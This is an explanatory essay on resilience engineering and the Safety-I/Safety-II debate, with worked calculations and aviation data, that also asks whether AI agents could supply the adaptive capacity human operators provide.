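# Human adaptability in resilience engineering, and whether AI agents supply it

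## What is resilience engineering?

Resilience engineering is the branch of safety research that studies how systems adapt to disturbances, including those nobody planned for. A "system" here means people and equipment together, such as a hospital ward, a control room or the team that keeps a website running. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on safety in health care (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), gives the example of a clinical guideline for asthma that runs to fifty pages or more. If the staff of a busy emergency department read all of it and carried out every item for each asthma patient, they would have almost no time left to treat anyone. So they pick out the steps each patient needs and fit them to the staff and beds available. The paper holds that hospitals work as well as they do because staff make these adjustments all day.

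### Where the field came from

Resilience engineering grew out of accident research and human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures. Woltjer, in *An overview of agility and resilience from crisis management to aviation*, adds cognitive systems engineering, which treats people and machines as one unit that perceives and decides. In *Safety-II in Practice*, Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, traces its name to a presentation that David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, gave to NASA in 2000, when the agency was looking for better ways to manage risky missions after a series of accidents in space exploration. Woods later used the 2003 loss of NASA's space shuttle Columbia as a standard example of an organisation that explains away warning signs under pressure to keep to schedule. Researchers first met to discuss resilience engineering in October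 2004, in the Swedish town of Söderköping. Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson then edited the book that set out the programme, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006).

In the book's *Prologue*, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight had often, perhaps always, dominated efforts to make systems safer. When something went wrong, people tried to prevent that event from happening again. Investigators had two models for working back from the harm to its causes. The domino model of 1931 treats an accident as a chain in which each event sets off the next. The later Swiss cheese model pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

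According to Hollnagel and colleagues, this method assumes that a system can be taken apart into components and that each component either works or fails. That description fits a valve fairly well, but not an emergency department, whose staff do better on some days than others and hardly ever stop functioning altogether. In Hollnagel and colleagues' account, safety thinking had reached an impasse by the end of the twentieth century. The 2006 book explained failure differently. People must constantly adapt to a complicated world with limited time and resources, so their adaptations are always approximate. Failures result from those same adaptations, even when no part has broken.

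This is the founders' own account of what came before them, and the white paper supports it more with argument than with measurement. The paper reports that hospital safety had improved very slowly despite decades of effort, but it offers no comparison showing that a different approach would have done better. It also acknowledges that most adverse events are simple enough for the older methods to handle.

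### Safety-I and Safety-II

Most people would say that safety is the absence of accidents. Hollnagel and colleagues call this view Safety-I. In Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and people achieve it by finding the causes of failure and removing them or putting barriers in their way. In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right under varying conditions.

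Air travel illustrates the difference between Safety-I and Safety-II. Hollnagel, Leonhardt, Licu and colleagues (2013), in an earlier version of *From Safety-I to Safety-II* for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, give the airline industry's figures for 2012: 75 accidents, fifteen of them fatal, in 37.5 million flights, or one accident per 500,000 flights. A Safety-I analyst studies the 75 accidents, while a Safety-II analyst also studies what pilots, controllers and engineers did on the other flights, because in this view people's everyday adjustments lead to both good and bad outcomes. An organisation that measures safety only by its accidents also has less to measure as it becomes safer, and if it has no accidents, it cannot show that its safety work achieved anything.

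The white papers present Safety-II as an addition to Safety-I, and nobody in this debate proposes to stop investigating accidents. The disagreement is over the people doing the work, who are the most variable part of the system. That variability makes them mainly a hazard under Safety-I and a resource under Safety-II.

Performance variability means the differences in how people do the same work from one occasion to the next. It includes deliberate adjustments to conditions, such as a nurse laying out equipment early because she expects a rush. Hollnagel and colleagues also mention passing conditions that can contribute to a bad outcome, such as a nurse having a headache or a doctor's colleagues celebrating his daughter's wedding. A claim that variability helps is much more plausible for deliberate adjustments than for the effects of these passing conditions.

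Resilience engineering distinguishes work-as-imagined, which is work as procedures and managers describe it, from work-as-done, which is work as people carry it out. The adjustments fill the gap between the two. Hollnagel and colleagues note that some publicly funded health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force, and that a hospital would come to a halt if its staff consulted them continuously. These policies are part of work-as-imagined, while work-as-done is what staff do on a shift with whichever policies they remember and have time for. Managers learn about work-as-done only at second or third hand and after a delay, so the procedures they write tend to be incomplete.

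### Adaptive capacity, robustness and resilience

A person or team can adjust only if they have spare time, knowledge, equipment, or permission to depart from the plan. Adaptive capacity is the ability, held in reserve, to change what one does when conditions change. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, stresses that this capacity has to exist before trouble arrives. His example is NASA's space shuttle mission control, whose teams built up skill at handling anomalies while expecting that the next one would not match anything they had planned for or practised.

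Often the right course is to stick to the plan, and Woods counts that as adaptation too, provided people keep checking whether the plan still fits the situation. Saturation is the point at which demands use up a person's, team's or system's capacity to respond. An intensive care unit with every bed full and every nurse occupied may still be treating its patients well, but it has no capacity left for another.

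With the title *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods objects to treating resilience as a state that a system has. He uses the word for what a system can do when conditions change, which distinguishes it from robustness. Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that were foreseen and designed for, which Woods calls "well-modeled disruptions" in his slides for a talk of the same title. Resilience is the ability to keep going through disturbances that nobody modelled. A hospital with a backup generator is robust to a power cut. Suppose the generator starts but the electronic drug cabinets stay locked. The staff then face an unforeseen condition, meaning a situation for which neither the designers nor the procedures prepared a response. Getting patients their medicines now depends on resilience.

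Woods argues that robustness and resilience don't always increase together. He draws on the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who showed in 2000 that systems tuned for high performance can withstand the disturbances they were built for and still be fragile to others. Woods says that as an organisation grows and its parts become more interdependent, its average performance improves, but large collapses make up a bigger share of its failures. He points to airlines that lost the ability to manage their flights when a computer service went down.

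Woods argues that such collapses would happen more often if people in certain roles did not keep catching the trouble early. They do this so smoothly that their managers hardly notice. He cites studies of how people adapt in emergency medicine, space missions and web operations, but the essay gives no count of the collapses they averted.

The word "resilience" also has other meanings, which Woods (2015) sorted into four groups, including rebound after a shock and robustness. To avoid confusion, he uses "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to extend its performance when events exceed what it was designed to handle.

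Hollnagel's usage, by contrast, became broader. EUROCONTROL's *The Systemic Potentials Management* (2021) sets his successive definitions side by side. In 2006 resilience was the ability to keep or regain a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. That is close to what safety researchers call recovery, which means bringing work back to an acceptable course after an error or disturbance in time to prevent or reduce harm, as when a pharmacist spots a wrong dose and phones the ward. By 2011 resilience had become the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so sustain operations under "expected and unexpected conditions". The 2021 working definition is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, with as many acceptable outcomes as possible, which is almost word for word the definition of Safety-II.

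The choice of definition matters once a machine does part of the work. A machine that handles a great variety of ordinary cases well would add to resilience in Hollnagel's later sense, but it would add to resilience in Woods's sense only if it also coped with cases outside that variety.

### Hollnagel's four abilities

Hollnagel breaks resilient performance down into four abilities, which his slides *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials* (2020) call potentials. With examples from air traffic control, they are:

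- Respond: to know what to do when something happens and be able to do it in time, as when two aircraft are on converging courses.
- Monitor: to keep watch on one's own work and on the surroundings for anything that may soon need a response, such as a sector filling up with traffic.
- Anticipate: to think about what could happen further ahead, including events that have never happened before, such as a sudden collapse in air travel.
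- Learn: to change how one responds and what one watches for in the light of experience, from days that went well as much as from days that went badly.

According to EUROCONTROL's paper, all four abilities are necessary at every level, from the controller at a screen to the regulator, though in different proportions. A fire brigade, for example, needs to respond more than it needs to anticipate. The paper also says, without giving figures, that all organisations put some effort into responding and many into learning, but few keep up their monitoring and very few seriously try to anticipate.

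Woods gives a similar list but replaces monitoring with synchronising, his term for adjusting how people in different roles coordinate as events speed up. Without it, each group can do its own job well and still get in the way of the others.

### AI agents and older automation

Much of what the field has written about machines concerns automation that follows fixed rules, such as an autopilot that holds an altitude or an alarm that sounds when a reading passes a threshold. An engineer decides beforehand which conditions the machine will detect and what it will do in each. EUROCONTROL's paper describes two principles that have guided automation projects in air traffic control. One, from 1951, is to have people and machines each do what they are best at. The other is to have machines take over gradually, first presenting information, then giving alerts and recommendations, and finally making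 some of the decisions.

Hollnagel and colleagues argue in their white paper that technology can run by itself only as long as its designers have completely specified its environment and nothing varies unexpectedly. Workplaces full of people never meet that condition, so people have to handle the variation that the machines cannot. The white paper cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that a designer who tries to get rid of the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be the awkward ones.

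An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including commands to other software. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program may read the error message, search the code, make a change, run the tests and, if they fail, try something else. The model produces each step from its training, its instructions and what has happened so far, rather than following a sequence that an engineer wrote in advance.

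Bainbridge's point therefore needs adjusting for AI agents. It assumes that a machine can do only what its designer worked out in advance, but an agent can attempt tasks that its designers never considered, though it may fail at them or do them badly without anyone noticing. For an agent, a condition is unforeseen only if its training and instructions also prepared no response to it. An engineer can check this for an autopilot by reading its rules, but it is harder to establish for an agent because nobody can list everything that a model's training prepared it for.

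Woods argued in a 2018 essay, before agents built on large language models came into use, that plans, procedures, automation and roles can never cover everything that will happen, because resources are finite and the world keeps changing. This applies to AI agents as much as to anything else people build, and to people themselves. He also claimed that catching trouble outside the plan is "a fundamentally human capability", whatever technology assists it. This second claim does not follow from the first. The evidence for it comes from observations of people making up for the limits of older machines, and only evidence about AI agents can settle whether it holds for them.

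## Why would varying human performance make work succeed?

Safety-II rests on an argument about ordinary work. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite make it in several places in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, and it is easier to judge with its steps in order:

1. Nobody can fully specify complex work in advance.
2. The people who do the work have limited time and information.
3. They therefore adjust what they do to the conditions, and their adjustments are approximate.
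4. The same adjustments lead to success on most occasions and to failure on a few.
5. Anyone who suppresses variability to prevent the failures therefore suppresses successes too.

### How the argument works

The first step of the argument relies on a distinction between tractable and intractable systems. A system is tractable if people can understand how it works, which usually means it behaves regularly and has a fairly simple description. An intractable system behaves irregularly and is likely to change before anyone has finished describing it. Hollnagel and colleagues call much of health care intractable and say that nobody can specify what clinicians should do, even in common situations.

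In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues (2022) describe an emergency department whose work instructions assume enough capacity for the patients who arrive. But the number of ambulances, free ward beds and the capacity for diagnostic tests all vary for reasons the department doesn't control. So the staff order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, decide who can wait, and borrow space in an assessment unit.

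Each of these adjustments is partly a guess. A doctor who orders a blood test before examining the patient saves time if the test turns out to be the right one. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that such adjustments are approximate but expect the result to be good enough under most conditions.

The authors claim that success and failure have a common source. On the day the doctor orders the wrong test, she is working the same way she does on every other day. They think that whatever goes wrong has very probably gone right many times before, so an investigator should start by finding out how it usually goes right. They also think bad outcomes come more often from several ordinary variations coinciding than from a single breakdown. The early test order might have done no harm if the shift had not changed before the result came back.

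The last step, that suppressing variability must suppress successes, assumes that the person doing it can't separate helpful adjustments from harmful variation. The authors do not state this assumption. The fifty-page asthma guideline supports it, but only as an extreme case. Most rules are much narrower, and someone who writes a narrow rule may well be able to tell what it will remove.

### Three claims of different strength

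The argument contains at least three claims, and the evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The weakest claim is that complex work needs some variability. Hardly anyone disputes this. Even Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-edited the field's founding book and later became a severe critic of Safety-II, accepts it. Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that engineers count on operators not to follow procedures blindly, and keep people in systems because people can adjust.

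A stronger claim is that people's adjustments are the main source of recovery, and of good outcomes generally. Hollnagel and colleagues make this claim when they call everyday variability "the reason why things go right". Supporting it would require comparing adjustment with everything else that helps work succeed, such as reliable equipment, training, sound procedures and the fact that many cases are easy.

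The strongest claim, made by Hollnagel and colleagues, is that constraining variability will "inevitably" damage the ability to get good results. Yet they want to keep many Safety-I practices, and they recommend managing variability "rather than just constraining it", which leaves room for some constraint. Their practical advice is therefore milder than this claim and does not depend on it.

They also concede that people will need to make few adjustments in tractable, well-engineered systems, which limits all three claims. Their examples are aviation, mining, manufacturing and the production of medicines. Some of these industries can also stop when conditions are bad. Airlines cancel flights in poor weather, and air traffic shut down when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010. An emergency department usually has to keep treating patients however bad the conditions are.

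The earlier *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, which Hollnagel co-wrote for EUROCONTROL, treated aviation differently. It classed air traffic management as a system that nobody can usefully break down into parts, and it credited everyday variability with making things go right there. The two papers may be compatible, since a controller's work could be less tractable than an aircraft. But which work counts as tractable is clearly a matter of judgement, and much depends on that judgement.

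### When adapting pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much adapting can help. Suppose that some cases fit the written procedure and others do not. A rigid worker always follows the procedure and succeeds in 99.9% of the cases that fit it and in none of the others. An adapting worker adjusts to every case as she sees it. She succeeds in 99% of the cases that fit, because she sometimes makes a needless change that goes wrong, and in 80% of the cases that don't.

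| Share of cases that do not fit the procedure | Rigid worker: successes per 1,000 cases | Adapting worker: successes per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 994 | 989 |
| 1.1% | 988 | 988 |
| 5% | 949 | 980.5 |

If 5% of 1,000 cases are misfits, the adapting worker averages 940.5 successes in the 950 cases that fit and 40 in the 50 that don't, for a total of 980.5. The rigid worker averages 949 successes in the cases that fit and none in the rest. If only 0.5% of cases are misfits, the rigid worker succeeds more often.

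Adapting lowers the success rate by 0.9 percentage points on cases that fit and raises it by 80 points on cases that don't. If *m* is the share of misfit cases, the two workers do equally well when 0.009 × (1 − *m*) = 0.8 × *m*, which gives *m* = 0.009 / 0.809, or about 1.1%.

So forcing the adapting worker to follow the procedure would do harm in a workplace with 5% misfit cases and good in one with 0.5%, although the worker and the procedure are the same in both. The concession about tractable systems amounts to saying that *m* is small in them. The claim that constraint is counterproductive can't be true everywhere, and checking it in a given workplace would require finding out the numbers there.

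The example also treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose a failure in a case that fits does ten times as much harm as a failure in a case that doesn't. In a pharmacy, for example, a needless change to a standard dose might kill a patient, while a rigid pharmacist who turns away an unusual prescription only delays treatment. The break-even share of cases that don't fit then rises from 1.1% to about 10%, so the rigid worker does less harm even when that share is 5%.

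A count of things that go right leaves this out. In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) notes that the literature on these approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree, and he uses risk science to fill the gap. One simple way to do this is to weight failures by their harm, as in the pharmacy.

A defender of resilience engineering could answer that a risk analyst needs some idea of what might happen, while resilience is for events that nobody thought of. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, report that some researchers think managing resilience adds nothing to managing risk, while others think it indispensable. Mentges and colleagues regard the two as complementary, with risk management for specific threats that people can foresee and resilience for disruptions that they can't.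 The defender's answer has some force against the calculation above, because an organisation can estimate how often familiar exceptions come up, but it can't easily estimate how often it will meet a situation it has never imagined, or how well its staff would cope.

### Does a high success rate show that adjustment works?

Hollnagel and colleagues observe that most work goes right. They illustrate this with a failure rate of one in 10,000, though they put the actual rate for hospital patients at between a few percent and 10%, depending on how one counts. They attribute the successes to the adjustments people make.

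The observation does not support that explanation by itself. With 0.5% misfit cases, the rigid worker in the example succeeds 994 times in 1,000 without ever adjusting anything. An observer who knew only his success rate might well credit him with great skill at adapting. Even with 5% misfit cases, where the adapting worker is clearly better, only 40 of her roughly 980 successes come from cases the procedure did not fit. Her adjustments explain why she does better than the rigid worker, but not why she succeeds in most cases.

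Hollnagel and colleagues could object that the example assumes too many cases that fit the procedure. In intractable work, they might say, almost every case calls for some adjustment, because no procedure covers which patient to see next or what to do while the scanner is busy. A worker who never adjusted would then fail in nearly every case, and nearly every success would depend on adjustment. This position is coherent, but it rests on how often strict compliance would have failed, which the white paper doesn't estimate. To estimate this, researchers would have to compare similar cases with and without the adjustment, or at least work out case by case what would have happened without it.

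In *The Emperor has no clothes*, a critique of Safety-II and related movements, Cooper (2020) dismisses as a truism the statement that people create success far more often than failure. He also shows that many people can be harmed even when the success rate is high. In 2019, about 125 million people worked in the United States, and 5,333 of them died of injuries at work. If 99.9% of workers had been unharmed, 125,000 would still have been harmed.

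Another difficulty is that more things can go right without fewer going wrong. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, a version of her critique for health care, gives the example of a chemical plant that meets its daily production quota while polluting its surroundings. She also argues that success makes people overconfident. After a long time without an accident, they come to believe that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed. A shortcut may have worked on a hundred shifts because the conditions that would make it dangerous have not yet come up. Hollnagel and colleagues see some of this danger, since they advise managers to stay alert to possible failure and guard against confirmation bias.

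Someone who reads only accident reports will overestimate how dangerous adjustment is, though they would probably underestimate it if they studied only days when work went well. *Safe by design?* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post on the differences between Leveson and resilience engineering, describes the resilience engineering view that people's adaptations usually contribute to safety, but that investigators often notice only the ones that contributed to an incident.

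### The missing evidence

Cooper's main complaint is that nobody has tested whether Safety-II makes work safer. He groups it with two related movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance, and finds no peer-reviewed evidence that any of them reduces injuries. He says that a 2018 review by Patriarca and colleagues, which covered 472 works on resilience engineering, reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Pillay's 2017 review of 46 works on safety management concluded that quantitative studies of the field's usefulness were "entirely missing".

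Cooper also cites evidence on a related idea, the positive performance indicators that the Australian construction industry has used since 1994. These measure what a company does for safety instead of how many people it injures. Cooper reports that researchers have rarely found a reliable link between these indicators and safety outcomes. If that is right, an organisation that scores well on activities meant to improve safety can't assume it has become safer.

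Verhagen and colleagues are much more sympathetic to Safety-II but agree with much of this. They write that studies that develop, test and evaluate Safety-II interventions seem scarce, and that researchers who map everyday work often struggle to show that the work improved afterwards.

They offer two partial replies. One is that some well-known successes in patient safety may have worked partly as Safety-II would predict. The Michigan Keystone project reduced bloodstream infections from catheters with, among other things, a checklist and a supply cart. Verhagen and colleagues point out that the teams also had to redesign their daily routines and adapt the checklist to their own wards. This reinterprets the project after the event, so it can suggest a hypothesis but hardly test one. The checklist also constrained how people worked, so the project's success is some evidence against the view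 that constraint is counterproductive.

They also reply that it is paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, which is a Safety-I measure. They suggest borrowing methods from education, such as portfolios that document how well an organisation learns. Such methods might show that an ability has grown, but patients care whether they come to harm, so researchers would still have to show that the ability reduces harm.

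Cooper also gives an example of what he thinks happens when people have too much discretion. Deep-sea fishing is one of the most dangerous industries. The master of each vessel is the only decision-maker, and masters go on fishing in worse and worse conditions. Cooper reports that the rate of fatal incidents halves where formal safety structures are in place, and he calls this the clearest available view of the two philosophies in action. It is less clear than he suggests, because Hollnagel and colleagues do not propose to abolish formal safety structures, and Cooper does not discuss what else may have differed between the fleets. Still, constraint seems to have saved lives in this case.

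The lack of trials weakens some Safety-II claims more than others. Anyone who watches an emergency department for a day can see, without a trial, that the staff have to adjust. The lack of trials is a much more serious problem for a consultant or hospital manager who promises that adopting Safety-II will reduce injuries.

### Leveson's objections

Leveson argues that Safety-I is a straw man. She writes that in forty years of safety engineering she has never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee and prevent everything. By her account, engineers expect operators to vary what they do, give them procedures for when time and information are short, and design systems to stay safe when someone's performance goes outside safe limits. She attributes the belief that variability is simply harmful to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of breaking factory work into standard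 motions to raise productivity. She says Taylorism never influenced engineering.

Verhagen and colleagues grant that one label can't do justice to the variety of safety science. In Hollnagel's defense, the 2015 white paper is about health care, and it says that the Safety-I view prevails there among policymakers, managers and regulators, while clinicians already combine it with Safety-II. Leveson also confirms part of the description she rejects. Her 2026 comparison describes standard safety engineering as explaining hazards by linear chains of failures and looking for a root cause, which is much of what Hollnagel objects to.

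The five steps of the argument don't depend on what engineers used to believe. If Leveson is right about the history, Safety-II is less new than its supporters think, but it could still be correct.

Leveson's examples of useful constraints are a stronger objection. Hollnagel wrote in his 2014 book that constraining variability cannot prevent failures, since it would also affect the good outcomes. Leveson replies that constraint is sometimes right even when it does affect them. For example, pilots must lock the cockpit door. An open door would be better in rare cases, such as the Germanwings flight that a pilot deliberately crashed, but people who want to harm the aircraft are a much more likely danger. As in the example of the two workers, the choice depends on weighing common cases against rare ones, and here that favors the rule.

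Safety researchers disagree about how far systems should rely on people to adapt. According to Surfing Complexity, Leveson thinks that depending on human adaptation for safety is dangerous, and that designers who leave a system in that condition have not done their job. Resilience engineers think this dependence is inevitable because complex systems are messy. Both could be right, since a hospital may be unable to manage unless its staff improvise and may also be in danger because it needs so much improvisation.

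### Random variation and guided adjustment

"Performance variability" covers both random variation and guided adjustment. Random variation is unrelated to what the case requires, as when a doctor types the wrong unit or a tired nurse misreads a label. In guided adjustment, a person notices a condition, changes what she does because of it, watches the result and corrects herself if necessary. Random variation can help only by luck, but guided adjustment should work better than chance because the person uses information about the case to choose her action.

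A worker in the invented example could instead vary at random. She would lose the same 0.9 percentage points on cases that fit the procedure, and her departures from it would happen to suit 2% of the cases that don't. She would do better than the rigid worker only if more than about 31% of cases didn't fit the procedure, compared with 1.1% for the worker who adapts to what she sees.

A worker who follows the procedure when it fits and adapts only when it doesn't would do better still. If 5% of cases are misfits and she recognises every one, she would succeed 989 times in 1,000. If she recognised only half of the misfits and followed the procedure for the rest, she would succeed 969 times, which is worse than adapting every time. To match the worker who always adapts, she has to recognise about 79% of the misfits, even if she never mistakes an ordinary case for an unusual one.

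Whether people can notice and correct a problem depends a good deal on the design of the system around them. Leveson says they must be able to see a hazardous state while there is still time to prevent a loss, have accurate and timely information about the system's current state, and have some action available that will change it. She describes cases in which an aircraft's autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilots learned of the trouble only when the autopilot could no longer do so, too late to diagnose it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the operators may have been able to adapt, but they had no means of acting because the tsunami had flooded the electrical supply they needed, which was in the basement.

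Leveson traces this idea to Jens Rasmussen, who once worked with Hollnagel and argued in 1987 that designers should make errors immediately visible and reversible. The "undo" button in a word processor, for example, makes typing errors reversible. Leveson applies both requirements to software that controls a process, because a program, like a person, can't respond to a hazard it doesn't detect.

Feedback can also guide people towards the wrong goal. The master of a fishing vessel sees the size of his catch at once, but he learns little about the next storm by returning safely from the last one. He may adjust skilfully to the fish and the market while the danger grows. Verhagen and colleagues mention referral and gatekeeping between emergency staff and other hospital clinicians as an example of adaptations that make sense locally but work badly for the hospital as a whole.

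The distinction also gives a better way to judge a constraint, by the kind of variation it removes. Leveson describes electronic prescribing systems that detect an apparently lethal dose or a wrong unit. Such a system can prompt the doctor to confirm the prescription instead of refusing it, so that she can correct a typing mistake but keep a dose she chose deliberately.

Verhagen and colleagues give a similar example from the other side of the debate. An experienced hospital secretary kept a personal checklist for patients on blood thinners who were due for surgery, although this was not formally her responsibility. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, she phoned the physicians to ask whether the departure was an oversight or a decision. Her checklist was an unplanned adjustment, and she used it to catch other people's unintended variation without stopping their deliberate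 choices.

Verhagen and colleagues recommend that hospitals match the approach to the work. Standard routines and checklists suit repeatable, controllable work, such as treating many similar patients in a highly specialised clinic. Work that involves large teams or patients with several illnesses needs more room for adjustment, because each additional barrier makes care more complex and may make it less safe. The COVID-19 pandemic showed that even routine departments sometimes have to adapt, so a hospital needs to revisit which approach suits which work.

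Resilience engineering offers less guidance on what to do when variability starts to cause trouble. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) maps how variation in one task affects the tasks that depend on it. He advises people to "dampen" variation that is getting out of control, but Verhagen and colleagues object that he does not specify how, apart from returning to the established methods of constraining what people do.

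## How often do people prevent failures, and how often do they cause them?

Supporters of Safety-II claim that people's adjustments are the main source of recovery. Testing this claim requires comparing the number of failures people prevent with the number they cause. Accident investigators have counted human errors for decades, but hardly anyone has counted the failures people prevent. The most serious attempts to do so come from aviation, where recorders store hundreds of measurements from each flight, and from hospitals, where researchers have counted the mistakes nurses catch.

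### What pilots and controllers told NASA

In 2018 several of NASA's research programmes were working towards aviation with more automation and fewer people. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues warned in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019) that nobody can properly estimate how safe an autonomous system will be without knowing what the people it replaces contribute to safety. They asked pilots and air traffic controllers how they handle routine problems, then looked for signs of the same behaviour in flight recordings.

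The team interviewed 21 pilots from a major airline between flights at a US airport. Each pilot described a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying, and the interviewers had follow-up questions on Hollnagel's four abilities (anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning). The interviewers did not ask how often such events happened, so the interviews provide examples but not rates.

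The twelve tower controllers had an average of 33 years' experience and took part on a day off. They first attended a presentation on resilience engineering, then gave individual interviews of about 45 minutes, filled in a questionnaire and joined a group discussion.

The team drew up a list of 17 strategies from the interviews. Pilots compared the fuel and time they had left with what they knew from experience they would need. They listened to other crews on the radio for signs that the plan would not work, and sometimes put off a decision until they knew more. Some of their actions helped only other people. For example, pilots who had struck a bird announced it on the shared frequency, which warned the crews behind them but gave their own crew extra work.

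The questionnaire asked the controllers how often they did such things:

| What the controllers reported | At least once a day | At least once a week |
|---|---|---|
| Showing resilient performance on the job | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Anticipating needs for planning and coordination | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Using judgement to improvise on standard procedures | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Making traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specifies | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
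| Inventing workarounds that suit the actual work better | 5 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

These answers make it hard to believe that controllers simply carry out procedures, but they are weak measurements. Twelve people estimated their own behaviour from memory, just after a talk that presented the behaviour as valuable. The wording of the questions also seems to have affected the answers, since ten controllers said they improvised on procedures every day but only seven said they made daily decisions that the procedures did not specify. The results also don't include an estimate of how often improvising made things worse.

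In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the pilots' union ALPA, NASA's team made the stronger claim that airline pilots spend "a vast majority of their time" on actions that create good safety outcomes or limit bad ones. The 2019 interviews can't support this because they did not measure how pilots spend their time.

### Looking for recoveries in flight recordings

People tend to remember their performance as better than recordings show, so Holbrook and colleagues checked whether two of the strategies appeared in flight recordings. One strategy was noticing early that time or space is running out. To look for it, they used 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent, which airlines treat as one sign of an unstable approach. A machine-learning program learned from these flights which patterns in a descent tend to come before the excess speed.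 The team then searched the 500 normal flights for cases in which the program's warning score rose and fell again.

In one such flight, the selected speed was higher than usual until somebody reset it, and the score dropped sharply. In another, the aircraft was descending very fast and gaining speed until the pilot slowed the descent. Both flights then passed 1,000 feet without setting off the airline's speed alarm.

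The pilots seem to have prevented an unstable approach on these two flights, but the team presents them as examples and does not count how many of the 500 flights were like them. The recordings also don't show why the first aircraft was fast. A controller may have asked for the speed, in which case the crew was coping with someone else's demand. But if the crew had chosen it carelessly, a count of recoveries would credit them with correcting their own mistake.

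To study the other strategy, managing priorities, the team analysed 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check that they work, but they can choose when. Nearly half the crews (48.8%) did this check at the same right-angle turn onto the taxiway beside the runway, and none did it before starting to taxi. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that by this turn a pilot can usually see the queue for take-off and has little navigating left to do.

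The Barcelona pattern is decent evidence that this variation is guided rather than random. But local custom might explain part of the pattern, and the data do not show whether a check at that turn finds more faults than a check anywhere else.

### Eighty percent of accidents and twenty percent of flights

Holbrook and colleagues compare the share of accidents that involve human error, which analyses put at up to 80%, with the share of flights on which the crew has to intervene because of an aircraft malfunction, which is 20%. In most of these malfunctions, the crew recovers smoothly. The 20% figure comes from *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by a working group of the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

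People who want to remove pilots usually cite only the 80%. Uber, which was planning a flying taxi service, argued in 2016 that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and that companies would therefore want full autonomy as quickly as possible. This assumes the aircraft would have been safe without a pilot.

The two percentages have very different bases, because there are so few accidents and so many flights. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, works this out as a thought experiment for the world's jets from 2007 to 2016, which made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents:

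| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Human action involved | 48,799,922 (crew managed a malfunction) | 310 (human error implicated) |
| No such human action | 195,199,690 | 78 |

By this count, crews managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident in which human error played a part.

In the table, "human action" means handling a fault in one column and making an error in the other, so the rows can't show whether intervening makes a flight more dangerous. Reading across them gives 6.4 accidents per million flights with human action and 0.4 per million without, which would wrongly suggest that intervening makes a flight sixteen times more dangerous. The same mismatch is a reason not to treat the 157,000 as a ratio of successes to failures, since a crew can handle a malfunction well and make an unrelated error an hour later.

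Both percentages also cover a broad range of events. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the FAA, notes that pilots are often the last line of defence, so an investigator who works backwards from a crash tends to find something they did wrong or failed to do. The 80% therefore includes accidents that began with a fault elsewhere and that a better crew might have stopped. The 20% includes every malfunction that needed the crew's attention, whether or not it endangered anyone.

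### A million interventions per fatal accident

Fatal accidents give a larger ratio. Holbrook and colleagues put the probability of being in a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight at 2 in 10 million. Dividing the share of flights with a malfunction by this probability gives

0.2 / 0.0000002 = 1,000,000.

So crews deal with about a million malfunctions for each fatal accident. Most of those malfunctions would not have killed anyone, so crews save fewer flights than that. For instance, if a sensor fails while its backup works, the crew has to switch over and run a checklist, but the passengers are never in danger.

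The comparison depends on *q*, the share of malfunctions that would have become fatal if nobody had acted. Crews avert roughly 1,000,000 × *q* fatal accidents for each one that happens. Nobody has measured *q*, but we can calculate how large it must be for people to prevent more fatal accidents than they cause. If the 80% figure also holds for fatal accidents, and if every accident involving human error would have been avoided without people, then people cause 0.8 fatal accidents for each one that happens. They therefore prevent more than they cause if *q* is above 0.8 in a million, or one malfunction in 1.25 million.

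That is a low threshold, since it seems very likely that more than one malfunction in 1.25 million would be fatal if nobody responded. In this limited sense, the figures support the claim that pilots prevent more deaths than they cause.

If an automated system replaced the pilots, it would handle some of the dangerous malfunctions, so the comparison depends on how many. The table below is based on the generous assumption that the system would prevent every accident involving human error and make no new errors of its own.

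| Share of malfunctions that would be fatal if nobody acted (*q*) | Fatal accidents averted by crews for each one that happens | Share of dangerous malfunctions the machine must handle to match the crews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20% |

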